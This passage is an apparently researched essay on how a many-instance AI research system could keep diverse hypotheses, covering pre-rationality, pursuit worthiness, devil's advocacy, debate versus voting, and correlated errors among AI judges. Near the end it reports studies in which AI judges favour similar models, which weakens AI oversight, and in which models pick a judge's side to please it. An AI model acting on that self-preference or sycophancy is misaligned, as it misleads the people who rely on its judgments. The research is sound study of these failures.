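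In these experiments, however, the shared beliefs covered every possible environment, and the agents' prior described well how the environments were generated. A seed can only pick out possibilities that the shared beliefs already include. If a system is wrongly certain about something, all its seeds will produce agents that are certain of it too.

### An instance that knows where its beliefs came from

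Agents with seeds only act as if their versions of the beliefs were right. Making a system's instances actually hold different beliefs would face an objection that the economist Robin Hanson raised about people. In *Uncommon Priors Require Origin Disputes* (2006), Hanson asks what a rational person should do on learning how she got her prior. If she learns that her strong conviction that fleas sing comes from an experiment on her brain, she should probably give it up.

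To make this precise, Hanson imagines each reasoner at an earlier point, before she knows which priors she and everyone else will receive. Her beliefs at that point are her pre-prior, q. Hanson's condition, which he calls pre-rationality, is

q(hypothesis, given the priors that everyone received) = her own prior for the hypothesis.

In other words, her prior should be what she would have concluded from the fact that these particular priors were handed out.

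Suppose a system tosses a coin to decide which of two instances gets a prior of 0.9 for the bacterial theory and which gets 0.1. The coin has nothing to do with ulcers, so if the pre-prior for the theory is 0.15, it stays at 0.15 however the coin lands. Pre-rationality then requires both instances to give the theory a probability of 0.15, and the assigned disagreement disappears before either has seen any evidence.

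Hanson gives the example of two astronomers who know the same data but disagree about whether the universe is finite. For this disagreement to be rational, neither can think that nature was just as likely to have switched their priors. Each must believe that his own prior would have been different if the universe were different, and that the other's prior tracks the truth only as far as it varies with his own. Genes and upbringing don't work like this, so Hanson concludes that most human disagreements are hard to defend as rational differences in priors.

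One can reject the condition on the grounds that a pre-prior also has to come from somewhere, and a reasoner who gave up every belief with an arbitrary origin would have none left. This reply is plausible for people, who have no neutral opinion to go back to, but much weaker for an instance that has just read an instruction to believe something, since the weights still contain the model's earlier opinion. The argument therefore applies better to copies of a model than to Hanson's astronomers. The system could hide the coin toss, but any capable instance that knows it is one of many copies could guess that there had been one. Training a variant until it holds the belief firmly would remove the old opinion, but the variant could still learn how its developer had trained it.

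### Working on an idea without believing it

The system can avoid the objection by not asking for belief at all. In the 1970s the philosopher Larry Laudan distinguished accepting a theory, which means judging it well enough supported to believe, from pursuing it, which means working on it. Fleisher (2022), in *Pursuit and Inquisitive Reasons*, applies the distinction to ulcers. He supposes, as an idealisation, that in 1980 a reasonable probability for the bacterial theory was about 0.15. Nearly all the research nevertheless assumed that the cause was acid. Warren and Marshall didn't need to think that the evidence favoured bacteria to have good reason to study them. (If a system had allocated its instances in the manner of seed sampling, roughly 15% of them would have been working on bacteria.)

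Some reasons to pursue a theory are not evidence for it, and may even be evidence against it. When nobody works on a theory, that suggests other experts think it is false, but also means one more researcher could learn a great deal. Facts that a theory explains badly count against it but give researchers something definite to work on. A test is worth running partly because it may show that the theory is wrong. Fleisher thinks these reasons justify pursuing a theory only if it is a live option. Warren and Marshall's theory met that standard because they had seen bacteria in stomach samples and Palmer hadn't used a silver stain.

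Curtis-Trudel, Roe and Voudouris (2025), in *How deep learning can justify pursuit, and why it matters*, turn this into a calculation. The worth of pursuing a hypothesis is its expected scientific value minus its expected cost. The expected value is the sum, over the three ways the work could end, of the probability of that ending multiplied by its value:

expected value = P(accept) × value of accepting + P(reject) × value of rejecting + P(undecided) × value of remaining undecided.

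Suppose work on the bacterial theory has a 15% chance of leading to acceptance, worth 100 units; a 60% chance of leading to rejection, worth 5 units because it removes a rival; and a 25% chance of settling nothing. The expected value is 15 + 3 = 18 units. The project isn't worth doing if it takes resources worth 20 units, but it clearly is if it takes resources worth 1 unit, even though the hypothesis is equally improbable in both cases.

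The calculation favours a system with many instances that each take few resources to run, because it can pursue ideas that a human field would have to ignore. Curtis-Trudel and colleagues note that even pursuing an idea known to be false can make sense, for example to improve a modelling technique. But they also warn of "illusions of pursuitworthiness", in which scientists overrate ideas because AI methods make them quick and easy to pursue.

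Keeping belief and pursuit apart also lets an instance give its assigned hypothesis a probability of 0.15 and report its results honestly, so the system doesn't have to discount them for an artificial prior. The instance can test a hypothesis it considers unlikely, just as a chemist screening compounds for a new drug tests them expecting nearly all to fail. Hanson's argument no longer applies, because all the instances can share one opinion and still do different work.

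An instance may not work as well on a hypothesis it doesn't believe. Fleisher cites research suggesting that people's bias towards their own theories can help a community, because committed researchers look harder for supporting evidence and find ways to rescue a theory from objections. An instance without that commitment might give up at the first ambiguous result. In Chen and colleagues' jailbreak experiment, the agents started from different ideas but soon converged, though they were allowed to drop those ideas. A system could instead tell an instance to continue until it has run certain experiments, which requires only that the instance follow instructions. Whatever allocates the system's resources would still have to decide whether to continue such work.

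### Hypotheses that nobody can assign

All of this concerns how to divide effort among hypotheses. A system can assign an improbable idea to an instance only if it can describe the idea. Generating hypotheses is a separate task, although Nyrup argues in a thesis on scientific reasoning that both tasks should be judged by whether the resulting hypotheses are worth pursuing.

The boundary isn't entirely strict, because a system can describe a gap without describing what fills it. For example, it could tell an instance to assume that acid doesn't cause ulcers and to find out what does. That instruction might well have led to bacteria. But the answers would still come from the same weights, so this helps with hypotheses the model usually passes over and does little for those it would almost never propose.

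Tom Zahavy of Google DeepMind thinks that today's language models lack abduction, the essential ability to propose new explanations. In *LLMs can't jump* (2026), he distinguishes it from induction, which generalises from many examples, and deduction, which derives consequences from premises. He concedes that a model could plausibly derive general relativity from Einstein's assumptions, but argues that it couldn't have proposed those assumptions, because there were too few data to generalise from and no premises to deduce them from.

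Zahavy supports this with one historical case study and no experiments, and "structurally incapable" is a strong conclusion to draw from a single case. The disproof of Erdős's unit distance conjecture a few months later is some evidence against it. *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (Zhang, 2026), a Chinese newspaper article on whether AI can make breakthroughs like Einstein's, reports that Sendhil Mullainathan of MIT called the disproof a real conceptual advance that introduced some small new abstractions, though it combined ideas already in the mathematical literature.

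Mullainathan's own research gave a less encouraging result. He and his colleagues trained a model on simulated planetary systems that all obeyed Newton's laws, hoping it would find the law of gravitation. Instead, it produced a different wrong law for each system. Its hypotheses were varied, but they did not include the single law that applied to all the systems.

*Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) links models' ability to make discoveries to their tendency to make things up. A discovery is by definition absent from the training data, so it has to come from the probability a model gives to statements it has never seen. The paper estimates this probability with a method that can also be used for animal species. If 20 of the 100 animals caught in a forest belong to species caught only once, the chance that the next animal belongs to a new species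 is about 20%. Similarly, the share of facts that appear only once in the training data indicates how much the data are missing. Most unseen statements are false, and the paper finds no boundary that fully separates potential discoveries from fabrications. Training a model never to make things up may therefore also make it less likely to discover anything.

#### Random mutation

One way around the model's preferences is to choose hypotheses partly at random. A program could randomly change some of an accepted theory's assumptions and give each altered theory to an instance to work out, so a change can be explored without a model first finding it plausible.

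How well this works depends on how much the right theory differs from the current one. If a theory consists of 20 yes-or-no assumptions and exactly five are wrong, there are 15,504 ways to choose which five to change, and a large system could try them all. With 100 assumptions and ten wrong, there are about 17 trillion, so the system would need either very fast tests or some guidance about which changes to try, and that guidance would again come from the model. Mutation also works only on assumptions that someone has written down. Astronomers who randomly changed the number and size of the circles in their models would have produced many new theories of the planets, but none that used an ellipse.

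#### Withheld data

A system could also keep some instances from learning the evidence or the theory that misleads the rest. This is easy with new evidence, since an instance can't know about an experiment that finished after its training unless someone tells it.

Knowledge already in the weights is much harder to withhold. *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?* (2026) studies prompts meant to do this. One tells the model that its memory ends on 31 December of a certain year and that it must assume it never learned anything later, however obvious it now seems. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) reports that such prompts don't reliably remove later knowledge, especially when the later events are only causally related to the question. An instance told to forget that acid causes ulcers might stop mentioning acid but still look for similar causes.

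#### Models trained on restricted text

The more thorough method is to train a model that has never read the misleading texts. Researchers have begun training models only on historical text, partly to test whether a model can reach later ideas. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed the best-known test, which is to train a model on knowledge up to 1911 and see whether it discovers general relativity.

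Zhang reports that the independent researcher Michael Hla trained a model on text from before 1900 and showed it observations that led to modern physics, such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal. The model once suggested that light breaks up into many independent pulses, which is close to the idea of light quanta. It mostly failed, and often imitated the language of old physics texts without seeming to understand how the phenomena were related.

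Even the partial success depended on hindsight. Hla chose observations that he knew had mattered, and he gave the model the lift thought experiment that Einstein used while developing general relativity. The model card for one version, *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6*, describes additional training on these kinds of puzzles. On unsolved problems, nobody can tell a model which anomalies will turn out to be important.

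The failures are also weak evidence about a superintelligence, because the historical models are so limited. One of the largest, talkie, has 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of historical English text. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes an experiment in which models trained only on text from before 1931 were given a few short programs in Python, a modern programming language, and then had to write new ones. With 100 attempts at each problem, they solved some. So a restricted model can do something quite unlike its training data when it is given suitable examples.

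Keeping later knowledge out is also difficult. Archives contain wrong dates and old books with modern introductions, and Zhang reports that a model meant to know nothing after 1930 sometimes answered questions about the 1950s correctly. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) checks for leaks by asking models about 2,344 events between 1700 and 2025, since a correct answer about an event after a model's cutoff suggests that later text got into its training data. Training a model without the acid theory would be even harder, because the theory's influence isn't confined to texts from particular years.

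Removing text also removes useful knowledge. A model that had never read about stomach acid wouldn't hold the orthodox view of ulcers, but it would know much less about the stomach. Someone also has to choose what to leave out. A developer who already doubts a theory can remove the texts that support it, but the most harmful errors are likely to be ones that nobody suspects. The system could instead train many variants, each without a different field or period, and give them all the same unsolved problems. It wouldn't need to know in advance which omission would help, but it would have to train many variants that didn't help.

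## Internal adversarial teams

An easier way to create disagreement is to tell some instances to attack others' conclusions. An attacker only has to look for faults, as referees do with a paper and rival laboratories do with a surprising result, so it can have the same knowledge and beliefs as the other instances. But a referee usually has different education and experience from the author, whereas an internal critic runs on the same weights as the instance it criticises.

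### Disagreement inside one chain of thought

The best evidence that one mind can usefully argue with itself comes from reasoning models, which developers train to write out a long chain of thought before answering. In *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026) gave 8,262 problems in logic, mathematics, science and other subjects to two of these models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, and to ordinary chat models built from the same base models. Another AI model then read their reasoning and counted how often they asked and answered their own questions, shifted perspective, set perspectives in conflict, or reconciled them.

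After controlling for the problem and the length of the text, DeepSeek-R1's reasoning was about 21 percentage points more likely than its counterpart's to contain shifts of perspective. For QwQ-32B, the difference was 38 points for shifts of perspective and 29 points for open conflict. In one chemistry problem, DeepSeek-R1's reasoning included an objection that the molecule in question wasn't benzene, while its counterpart didn't correct itself and got the wrong answer. These behaviours were more common on harder problems. Kim and colleagues call the result a "society of thought".

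However, text that looks like a debate may not be what produces the answer. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) points out that developers reward chains of thought for leading to correct answers, and that people are tempted to read them as a record of what the model is doing because they resemble a coherent argument. Kim and colleagues therefore ran two experiments to test whether the conversational style affects accuracy.

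In the first, they used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activity into thousands of separate features, on a small model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1. They picked out a feature that is active when somebody in a conversation expresses surprise, as with "Oh!", and strengthened or weakened it while the model did 1,024 arithmetic puzzles. A typical puzzle is to make 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4, which can be done with (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. The model normally solved 27.1% of the puzzles. It solved 54.8% with the feature strengthened and 23.8% with it weakened.

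Strengthening the feature increased conflict between perspectives, but it also made the model check its results nearly six more times per puzzle. Kim and colleagues estimate that only about a fifth of the gain came through checking and similar habits, and their analysis treats the rest as a direct effect of the feature. So the experiment shows that something about the conversational style helps, but not that it is the disagreement.

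In the second experiment, they trained a small base model on the same kind of puzzle and rewarded it only for correct answers in the right format. Its accuracy rose from near zero to about 58%, and conflicts between perspectives became more common although nothing rewarded them. They also trained some models on worked examples before the reward training. After 40 steps of that training, a model that had seen examples written as dialogues was right about 38% of the time, compared with 28% for one that had seen the same problems solved in a single voice. With a different base model the gap was wider, at 40% for dialogues and 18% for a single voice after 150 steps.

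All these problems had known answers, which matters a great deal for research. A critic with exactly the same knowledge as the proposer can still catch a mistake, because checking whether a proposed solution makes 32 takes only arithmetic. The reward also depended on someone having the answer, so nobody in 1980 could have rewarded a model for arguing its way to the correct cause of ulcers, which was not yet known.

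### A society of minds, and a sceptical reply

In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, published in *Science*, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), two of whom worked on that study, argue that the usual picture of superintelligence as one enormous mind is almost certainly wrong. They say earlier leaps in intelligence came from joining minds into larger units through language, writing and institutions. In their example, a Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts didn't understand how they affected the economy, but the system he worked in was more capable than he was.

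They point out that today's reasoning models produce only a single conversation, and they want designers to build models that run many in parallel, with deliberate devil's advocacy. An agent with a hard problem could start an internal society of copies. Any member that got stuck could start a smaller society, which would dissolve once it had solved its part. They argue that an agent's identity matters less than how well it fills its role, just as a court has a judge, attorneys and a jury regardless of who fills those roles.

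If that is right, copies of one model could fill opposing roles. Courts give this idea some support, because lawyers argue for whichever side hires them and often do it well. But the evidence in a trial comes from witnesses, not from the lawyers. If the whole legal profession wrongly trusted some forensic test, neither lawyer would think of challenging it. Evans and colleagues want people and many separate AI systems to check one another, rather than relying on internal societies alone, and they say that no single concentration of intelligence should regulate itself.

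In a friendly but sceptical blog post, *Superintelligence, collective stupidity, and the AI agents of the future*, the network scientist Petter Holme replies that groups also have mechanisms of collective stupidity. His example is academic science, which is getting diminishing returns from its growing effort. Perhaps collective intelligence outweighed collective stupidity while humanity built up its present knowledge, which AI models have now absorbed, and the two have since come into balance. In that case, societies of agents might get no further than people have.

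Holme doesn't claim to know which account is right, and he offers no measurements. More usefully, he suggests no longer arguing from analogies with human society, because developers may soon optimise AI agents into something quite unlike people. He admits using such analogies himself. The next question is what happens when people build such teams and measure the results.

### What an internal critic can't see

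The philosophers Daniel Singer and Luca Garzino Demo share Evans's enthusiasm for groups but doubt that one model can supply the members. *The Future of AI is Many, Not One* (2026) argues that when a model criticises its own answer, it draws on the same probability distribution that produced the answer and any error in it. The blind-spot argument therefore applies to critics too. If the model's training data lacked information about some chemical interaction, its critics will generally lack it as well. The model produces the most likely criticism from a model of its type, which isn't an independent check.

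An internal critic is unlikely to supply knowledge that the model lacks, but it can catch careless mistakes. Telling a model to look for faults changes the probabilities of its outputs, and it may recognise a mistake that it often makes. Suppose a model writes 100 proofs, of which 40 are faulty. Thirty contain slips, and ten rely on a false belief that all its instances share. A critic catches each slip 80% of the time but never questions the false belief. One critic leaves 16 faulty proofs. Three critics, if they miss slips independently, leave about ten, and adding more would not reduce that number. Someone who counted only the errors removed would still think the criticism was working well.

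Singer and Garzino Demo describe three ways to make agents differ. The first is randomness. Raising the temperature, for example, might free an instance from a common misconception. The second is perspective, which comes from the prompt. An instance told to reason about a social crisis as an economist will attend to incentives, and one told to reason as a political theorist will attend to power. The third and deepest is constitution, meaning different training data or architecture. For instance, they expect a model that combines neural networks with formal logic to be less prone to the false associations that mislead a language model.

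They grant that perspective brings some of the benefits of a diverse group without a second model. This seems to conflict with their dismissal of devil's advocates, since a prompt assigns the role in both cases. The two claims are compatible if a prompt can bring out knowledge the model has but isn't using, but can't supply knowledge it lacks. A critic told to think like a microbiologist might ask how Palmer had stained his samples. It could object to the stain only if the training data contained some reason to distrust that stain.

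Many current models have a "mixture of experts" design, which resembles an internal team because each piece of text passes through only some parts of the network. However, Singer and Garzino Demo point out that developers train all the parts together towards one objective, so they share the same blind spots.

Despite the paper's title, little of this requires more than one owner. A single developer could train models on different data and with different architectures, and the result would still be one superintelligence in the sense used here. Singer and Garzino Demo give a different argument against a single organisation. In a hierarchy, a cautious manager could suppress a wild hypothesis before anyone developed it, so they favour separate groups of agents with partly competing goals.

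### Teams that talk themselves into agreement

In *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Chen, Tong and colleagues (2026) tested how discussion affects the variety of a team's ideas. (They are not the Chen and colleagues who studied automated safety research.) They collected over 10,000 research proposals on 20 AI topics. In most experiments, three instances of DeepSeek-V3 discussed a topic for several rounds and then wrote one proposal, and the researchers repeated this 50 times for each topic. The teams differed in the roles their prompts gave them.

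Flat teams of first-year doctoral students produced the most varied proposals, with a Vendi score of 8.08, and interdisciplinary teams of senior experts produced the least varied, with 4.65. On neuroscience, the experts kept recombining multi-scale modelling, synaptic plasticity and clinical uses. The "students" proposed work on topics including memory replay, attention, and alternatives to the standard way of training neural networks. DeepSeek-V3 itself rated the experts' proposals slightly higher for overall quality, at 8.50 out of 10 compared with 7.88, but the students' proposals seemed more workable.

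Even the most varied teams scored well below 20 on proposals pooled from all 20 topics, so the scores aren't literal counts of ideas. They do seem to rank sets of proposals sensibly, since five doctoral students who compared pairs of sets agreed with the Vendi score 87% of the time.

Chen and colleagues attribute the experts' lack of variety to hierarchy. In one transcript, the leader told one collaborator to cover brain imaging and another to cover its limitations. The second began by "building on" the first, neither suggested another direction, and the final title recombined what the leader had asked for. Collaborators opened with phrases like "building on" in about 61% of sessions with a leader, and phrases that signalled disagreement appeared in fewer than 1%.

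But the scores don't consistently support this explanation. Teams with a leader came second of the five types on the pooled measure, at 6.93. When the researchers scored each topic separately, teams with a leader scored lower than teams of equals (2.29 compared with 3.09). In another test, where all the agents were equals, those labelled senior scored slightly higher than those labelled junior. In a third, where every agent saw the whole conversation, senior researchers scored 3.13 and first-year students only 2.24, the reverse of the study's main result. How a team is organised affects the variety of its proposals, but the study doesn't establish which organisation is best.

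Making teams larger added little diversity. When Chen and colleagues went from three agents to seven, the total Vendi score rose from 3.09 to 3.32, so the proposals became about 7% more varied. They also divided the score by the number of agents and found that this ratio fell from 1.03 to 0.47, but it would have fallen to 0.44 if the total score hadn't changed.

They also gave each of the three agents a different model (DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4o or Claude Sonnet 4). The score for interdisciplinary experts rose from 2.20 to 2.94 per topic. Flat student teams gained nothing in a test on five topics, but in a larger test on all 20, their score rose from 2.76 to 3.40, with gains on 19 topics. The comparison teams used only DeepSeek-V3, and teams using only GPT-4o or only Claude might have been more varied than those. Still, mixing models helped the expert teams most, which suggests that different models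 are less likely to settle on the same safe proposal.

### Why debate doesn't raise the average

*Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) gives a mathematical reason to doubt that discussion makes a team's members more accurate when they are alike. Such a gain in accuracy could make discussion worthwhile even if the team lost some variety.

In their model, each agent keeps a tally for every possible answer, much as Zollman's scientists do for successes and failures. It gives each answer with a probability equal to that answer's share of its total tally. In each round, it sees its own answer and those of the agents it is connected to, and adds one to an answer's tally each time it sees that answer.

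Suppose five agents each start with a tally of 3 for the right answer and 2 for the wrong one, so each is right 60% of the time. On average, three of the five answers in the first round will be right. An agent that sees three right answers and two wrong ones updates to (3 + 3)/(5 + 5), which is still 60%. If four answers happen to be right, its probability rises to 70%, and if only two are right it falls to 50%. These possibilities balance out exactly:

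expected belief after a round = belief before the round.

Mathematicians call such a process a martingale. The standard example is the fortune of a gambler who makes only fair bets. It goes up and down, but its expected value never changes. The result holds only if each agent listens to agents that are, on average, as likely to be right as it is. Copies that start with the same beliefs and all hear one another meet this condition.

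Voting, by contrast, does help. Each of the five agents is right 60% of the time on average, but a majority of them would be right 68% of the time before any debate. One round of debate leaves their average accuracy unchanged but makes them more likely to be right or wrong together, so a majority vote is then right only 67% of the time.

Choi and colleagues found much the same in experiments. Across seven sets of questions, one instance of the small model Qwen2.5-7B averaged 72.1% accuracy. Five instances averaged at most 73.8% when they debated and 76.9% when they simply voted. The corresponding figures for Llama 3.1 8B were 62.0%, 69.9% and 72.4%. The researchers also gave the Qwen instances personas on two sets of questions, which didn't change which method was more accurate. On medical questions, the best debate result beat voting both without personas (81.6% to 79.4%) and with them (84.2%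 to 82.4%). On school mathematics, voting was better either way.

The theorem is limited because its agents count answers and ignore the arguments for them. In a real debate, a valid proof should persuade more people than an invalid one, which would raise the expected belief in the right answer. Choi and colleagues showed how much this could matter by rigging a debate so that any agent that reached the right answer kept it. With five rounds of debate, average accuracy rose from 71% to 83%. This method requires knowing the answer, so nobody could use it on an unsolved problem. When Choi's team used the majority's answer as a stand-in, debate improved but still did slightly worse than a plain vote.

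So debate among copies works only if something in it makes the true answer more likely to win. Checking the sum does this in the arithmetic puzzles, and a proof can do it in mathematics. The small models in these experiments apparently weren't good enough at recognising sound arguments for debate to beat a vote, but much more capable models may be. A superintelligence would presumably be excellent at recognising them, except where a sound argument depends on something that all its instances disbelieve.

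### Opponents who mean it

People have long suspected that an assigned opponent is a poor substitute for a real one. In *On Liberty* (1859), Mill argued that we can't judge an opposing view fairly if we hear it only from our own teachers, in their words and with their refutations. We have to hear it from people who believe it and will do their best to defend it. But he also thought that if an important truth had no opponents, people should invent some and give them the strongest arguments a skilled devil's advocate could think of.

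*Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) compared groups containing a sincere dissenter with groups containing a devil's advocate, someone assigned to argue against the majority. Members of the devil's advocate groups either didn't know what the advocate really thought, knew that the advocate agreed with the assigned position, or knew that the advocate disagreed with it. Groups with a sincere dissenter came up with more and better solutions than all three kinds of devil's advocate group. An earlier study had found that devil's advocates mainly led people to think of further support for their original view.

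Surprisingly, an advocate who was known to believe the assigned position still did worse. Belief evidently wasn't enough once people knew that someone had asked for the argument. Spirituality & Health's *How to make the best decisions* (2018) describes another of Nemeth's experiments, in which participants discussed how much compensation to award in a legal case. All the arguments they saw from other people were written in advance. Some participants believed that a dissenter truly favoured a high award, and others believed that the experimenter had asked the dissenter to take this position. The arguments were identical, so any difference in the participants' thinking had to come from what they believed about the dissenter.

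In a Behavioral Scientist interview, *Stop Playing Devil’s Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth says that someone who truly disagrees stimulates our own thinking, but that we can't properly argue with someone who is pretending. She adds that even a dissenter who is wrong can free others from the pressure of a unanimous majority. On this account, much of the value of dissent comes from its effect on listeners, even if the arguments themselves add nothing new.

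### Which failings would an AI share?

A human devil's advocate may argue half-heartedly because the effort brings no reward and annoys colleagues. Annoying colleagues is not a problem for an instance of a model, and Singer and Garzino Demo note that differences between models cause none of the personal friction that makes diverse human teams hard to run. It is less clear how well a model argues against its own opinion. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) found the effect described in its title, but judges who compared arguments in pairs rated those that went against the model's beliefs as better. Models may therefore construct good arguments for views they reject but present them less convincingly.

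More worryingly, the same paper found that models allowed to choose which side to defend tended to choose the judge's side when the judge's persona conflicted with their own beliefs. Together with the deferential openings in Chen's transcripts, this suggests that current models share the human tendency to side with whoever has authority. A developer might train this out of them, or might conceal the rest of the system's conclusions from the critics, which is easier with instances than with people because an instance has access only to the text it receives.

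It is an open question whether instances discount an assigned critic, as Nemeth's participants did. They might, because they learned from human writing. But the system could avoid telling them that it had assigned the criticism, or attribute the criticism to another laboratory. A capable instance might work out what the system had done, but the system still has a better chance of preventing this discounting than a committee whose members all know one another.

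Sincere dissenters also have a reason for their belief, which better role-play can't provide. Warren disagreed with other specialists because he had seen bacteria in his patients' biopsies. An instance assigned to defend the bacterial theory would have only the same knowledge and evidence as the other instances, however hard it argued. It would be a more useful opponent if it could run its own experiments, or if the developer had trained it on different data.

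Carefully chosen instructions could get a little further without either. An instance that trusted Palmer's stain would probably approve his report if asked to review it. If told instead that his conclusion was false and asked how that could have happened, it might list the stain, the choice of patients and the handling of the tissue, even if it thought each was unlikely to be at fault. Other instances could then try a different stain. But the same instruction would produce just as many objections to a sound conclusion, so the system would still have to decide which objections were worth testing.

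## One final arbiter

A system's final decision procedure, or arbiter, has to choose which objections to test and later which conclusions to accept. Even with many hypotheses and capable critics, a system could lose most of their benefit if its arbiter always chose the same kind of idea.

An arbiter's work includes three jobs that are easy to confuse. The first is allocation, which means deciding what to investigate before there are any results. In the ulcer case, it determined whether anybody would search biopsies for bacteria. The second is judging merit by weighing the available evidence and arguments, as gastroenterologists did when they heard the bacterial theory. The third is checking a theory against an external test, such as an experiment or a proof that a computer can verify. One test of the bacterial theory was whether ulcers stayed away after treatment eradicated the bacteria.

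Among people, different bodies usually do these jobs. Funders allocate money, referees judge papers, and whether patients recover doesn't depend on what anyone thinks of the hypothesis. In a single system, one procedure might allocate resources, judge merit and choose which tests to run. Its mistakes in allocation would be the hardest to notice, because a hypothesis that gets no resources produces no evidence that rejecting it was wrong.

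### Hierarchies and polyarchies

*The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1986) studies how an organisation's structure affects its mistakes when the people who screen projects are fallible. In a hierarchy, a project goes ahead only if every evaluator approves it. In a polyarchy, any one evaluator can approve it. For example, an inventor turned down by one bank can go to another.

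Suppose an evaluator accepts 70% of good projects and 30% of bad ones. If approval from any one of three such evaluators is enough, and they judge independently, the group rejects a good project only when all three do. This happens 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 2.7% of the time, compared with 30% for a single evaluator. But the group also approves 1 − (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7) = 65.7% of bad projects, compared with 30% for a single evaluator.

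| Who decides | Good projects lost | Bad projects let through |
|---|---|---|
| One evaluator | 30% | 30% |
| Three independent evaluators, any may approve | 2.7% | 65.7% |
| Three independent evaluators, majority decides | 21.6% | 21.6% |
| Three independent evaluators, all must approve | 65.7% | 2.7% |
| Three identical evaluators, any of these rules | 30% | 30% |

Three identical evaluators do no better than one because they always agree. If three evaluators share one verdict on half of the projects and judge the rest independently, their error correlation is 0.5. When approval from any one of them is enough, they reject 16% of good projects and approve 48% of bad ones.

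The best rule depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Out of 1,000 hypotheses of which ten are right, one evaluator would on average fund 7 right ones and 297 wrong ones. Three independent evaluators using the permissive rule would fund 9.7 right ones and 650 wrong ones, or about 130 more wrong hypotheses for each additional right one. That trade is worthwhile only if projects are cheap.

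An earlier paper in the same research programme, *Human fallibility and economic organization* (1985), says that enough fallible evaluators, suitably arranged, could decide perfectly if their decisions are better than random, and that only the cost prevents this. The claim fails if the evaluators' errors are too closely related, which could be a problem for copies of one model even if they seem to remove the cost.

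Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, calculated how much this matters. In their model, each evaluator's verdict depends on a score with a shared part and a private part, and ρ is the correlation between two evaluators' scores. If each evaluator is right with probability p, the error rate of a majority approaches

Φ(−Φ⁻¹(p)/√ρ)

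as the committee grows, where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. With p = 0.7 and ρ = 0.6, the limit is about 25%. An enormous committee would therefore be only slightly better than one evaluator, who is wrong 30% of the time.

They then collected 174,384 votes from 28 language models, which approved or rejected factual claims, mathematical solutions, computer programs and answers that might be popular misconceptions. For open models from different families, ρ averaged about 0.6. For repeated votes by one model, the median ρ was 1.00, and a majority of three votes hardly reduced the losses. In *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026), combining three different models raised accuracy by about one percentage point, whereas independent errors would have raised it by about nine.

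Correlated errors can also make unanimity a poor sign of quality. Suppose three evaluators judge good projects independently but make the same mistakes on bad ones, all approving the same 30% and rejecting the rest. A good project gets three approvals 34% of the time and a bad one 30% of the time, so unanimous approval is almost no evidence that a project is good. Exactly two approvals would show that it is good, because the evaluators never disagree about a bad project. An arbiter that treats agreement among its instances as confirmation could therefore be most confident in its least reliable judgments.

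Centralisation also makes outcomes depend more on who is at the centre. In *Managerial quality in centralized versus decentralized economic systems* (1986), Sah and Stiglitz found that the quality of managers varies more over time when fewer people appoint them. A very capable person at the centre improves many appointments, and a poor one presumably makes as many worse. Something similar could happen if the arbiter helps to train its successor.

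### When the judge resembles the proposer

An arbiter that runs on the same weights as the instances it judges may share their errors as well. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, tested whether language models give better marks to models that resemble them. Nine judges marked written answers to difficult questions as right or wrong without seeing the correct answers. The researchers measured the similarity of two models by how much they agreed beyond what their accuracy alone would produce:

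similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

For example, two models that each answer 80% of yes-or-no questions correctly would agree 68% of the time if their errors were independent. If they actually agree 90% of the time, their similarity is (0.90 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68), or about 0.69.

Judges tended to give higher marks to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84. Some of this reflects ability, since good models resemble good judges, but correlations of 0.35 to 0.65 remained after controlling for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked a small Qwen model right on 71% of the questions and a larger Llama model right on 67%, although the Llama model did better on multiple-choice versions of the questions, by 51% to 41%.

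A judge without an answer key can only compare an answer with its own beliefs, so it will tend to mark a mistake it shares as correct, even without favouritism in the ordinary sense.

*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) looked for a similar bias in choices between two answers, using four families of open models. It compared how often different judges supported the same family's answers, so that a judge wouldn't look biased just because its own family gave better answers. Each family got between 3.4 and 8.4 percentage points more support from its own judge than from the others. Human ratings of the answers didn't explain the difference.

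Familiarity may explain part of the effect. Judges found text from their own family easier to predict, and allowing for this reduced the estimated effect by 61%. If arbiters do favour predictable text, they will tend to undervalue unusual hypotheses, which is a serious fault in research. A more basic problem is that swapping the order of the two answers reversed the winner in 55% of comparisons. These are old models, and better ones may judge more consistently.

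Adding a second judge from the same family helps only a little. *Chain-of-Models* (2026) found that a Qwen auditor corrected only a fraction of the errors that misleading cues had caused in a Qwen judge. An auditor from another family could do better, but which auditor worked best depended on the bias.

The evidence from scientific peer review is more favourable to a single arbiter. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), 45 scientists rated 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from Nature and its sister journals. A reviewing agent based on GPT-5.2 scored 60.0% on a combined measure of correctness, importance and supporting evidence, compared with 48.2% for the best-rated human reviewer of each paper. About a quarter of the AI reviewers' criticisms raised issues that no human had mentioned.

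However, pairs of AI reviewers overlapped on 21% of their criticisms, compared with 3% for pairs of people, even though the three AI models came from different companies. Part of the gap may come from the instructions, which limited each AI reviewer to five criticisms and may have led it to choose the most obvious faults. Human reviewers averaged about nine. Still, an organisation that could have only one reviewer might reasonably choose the AI, but if it already had one, it would probably gain more from adding a person than a second AI.

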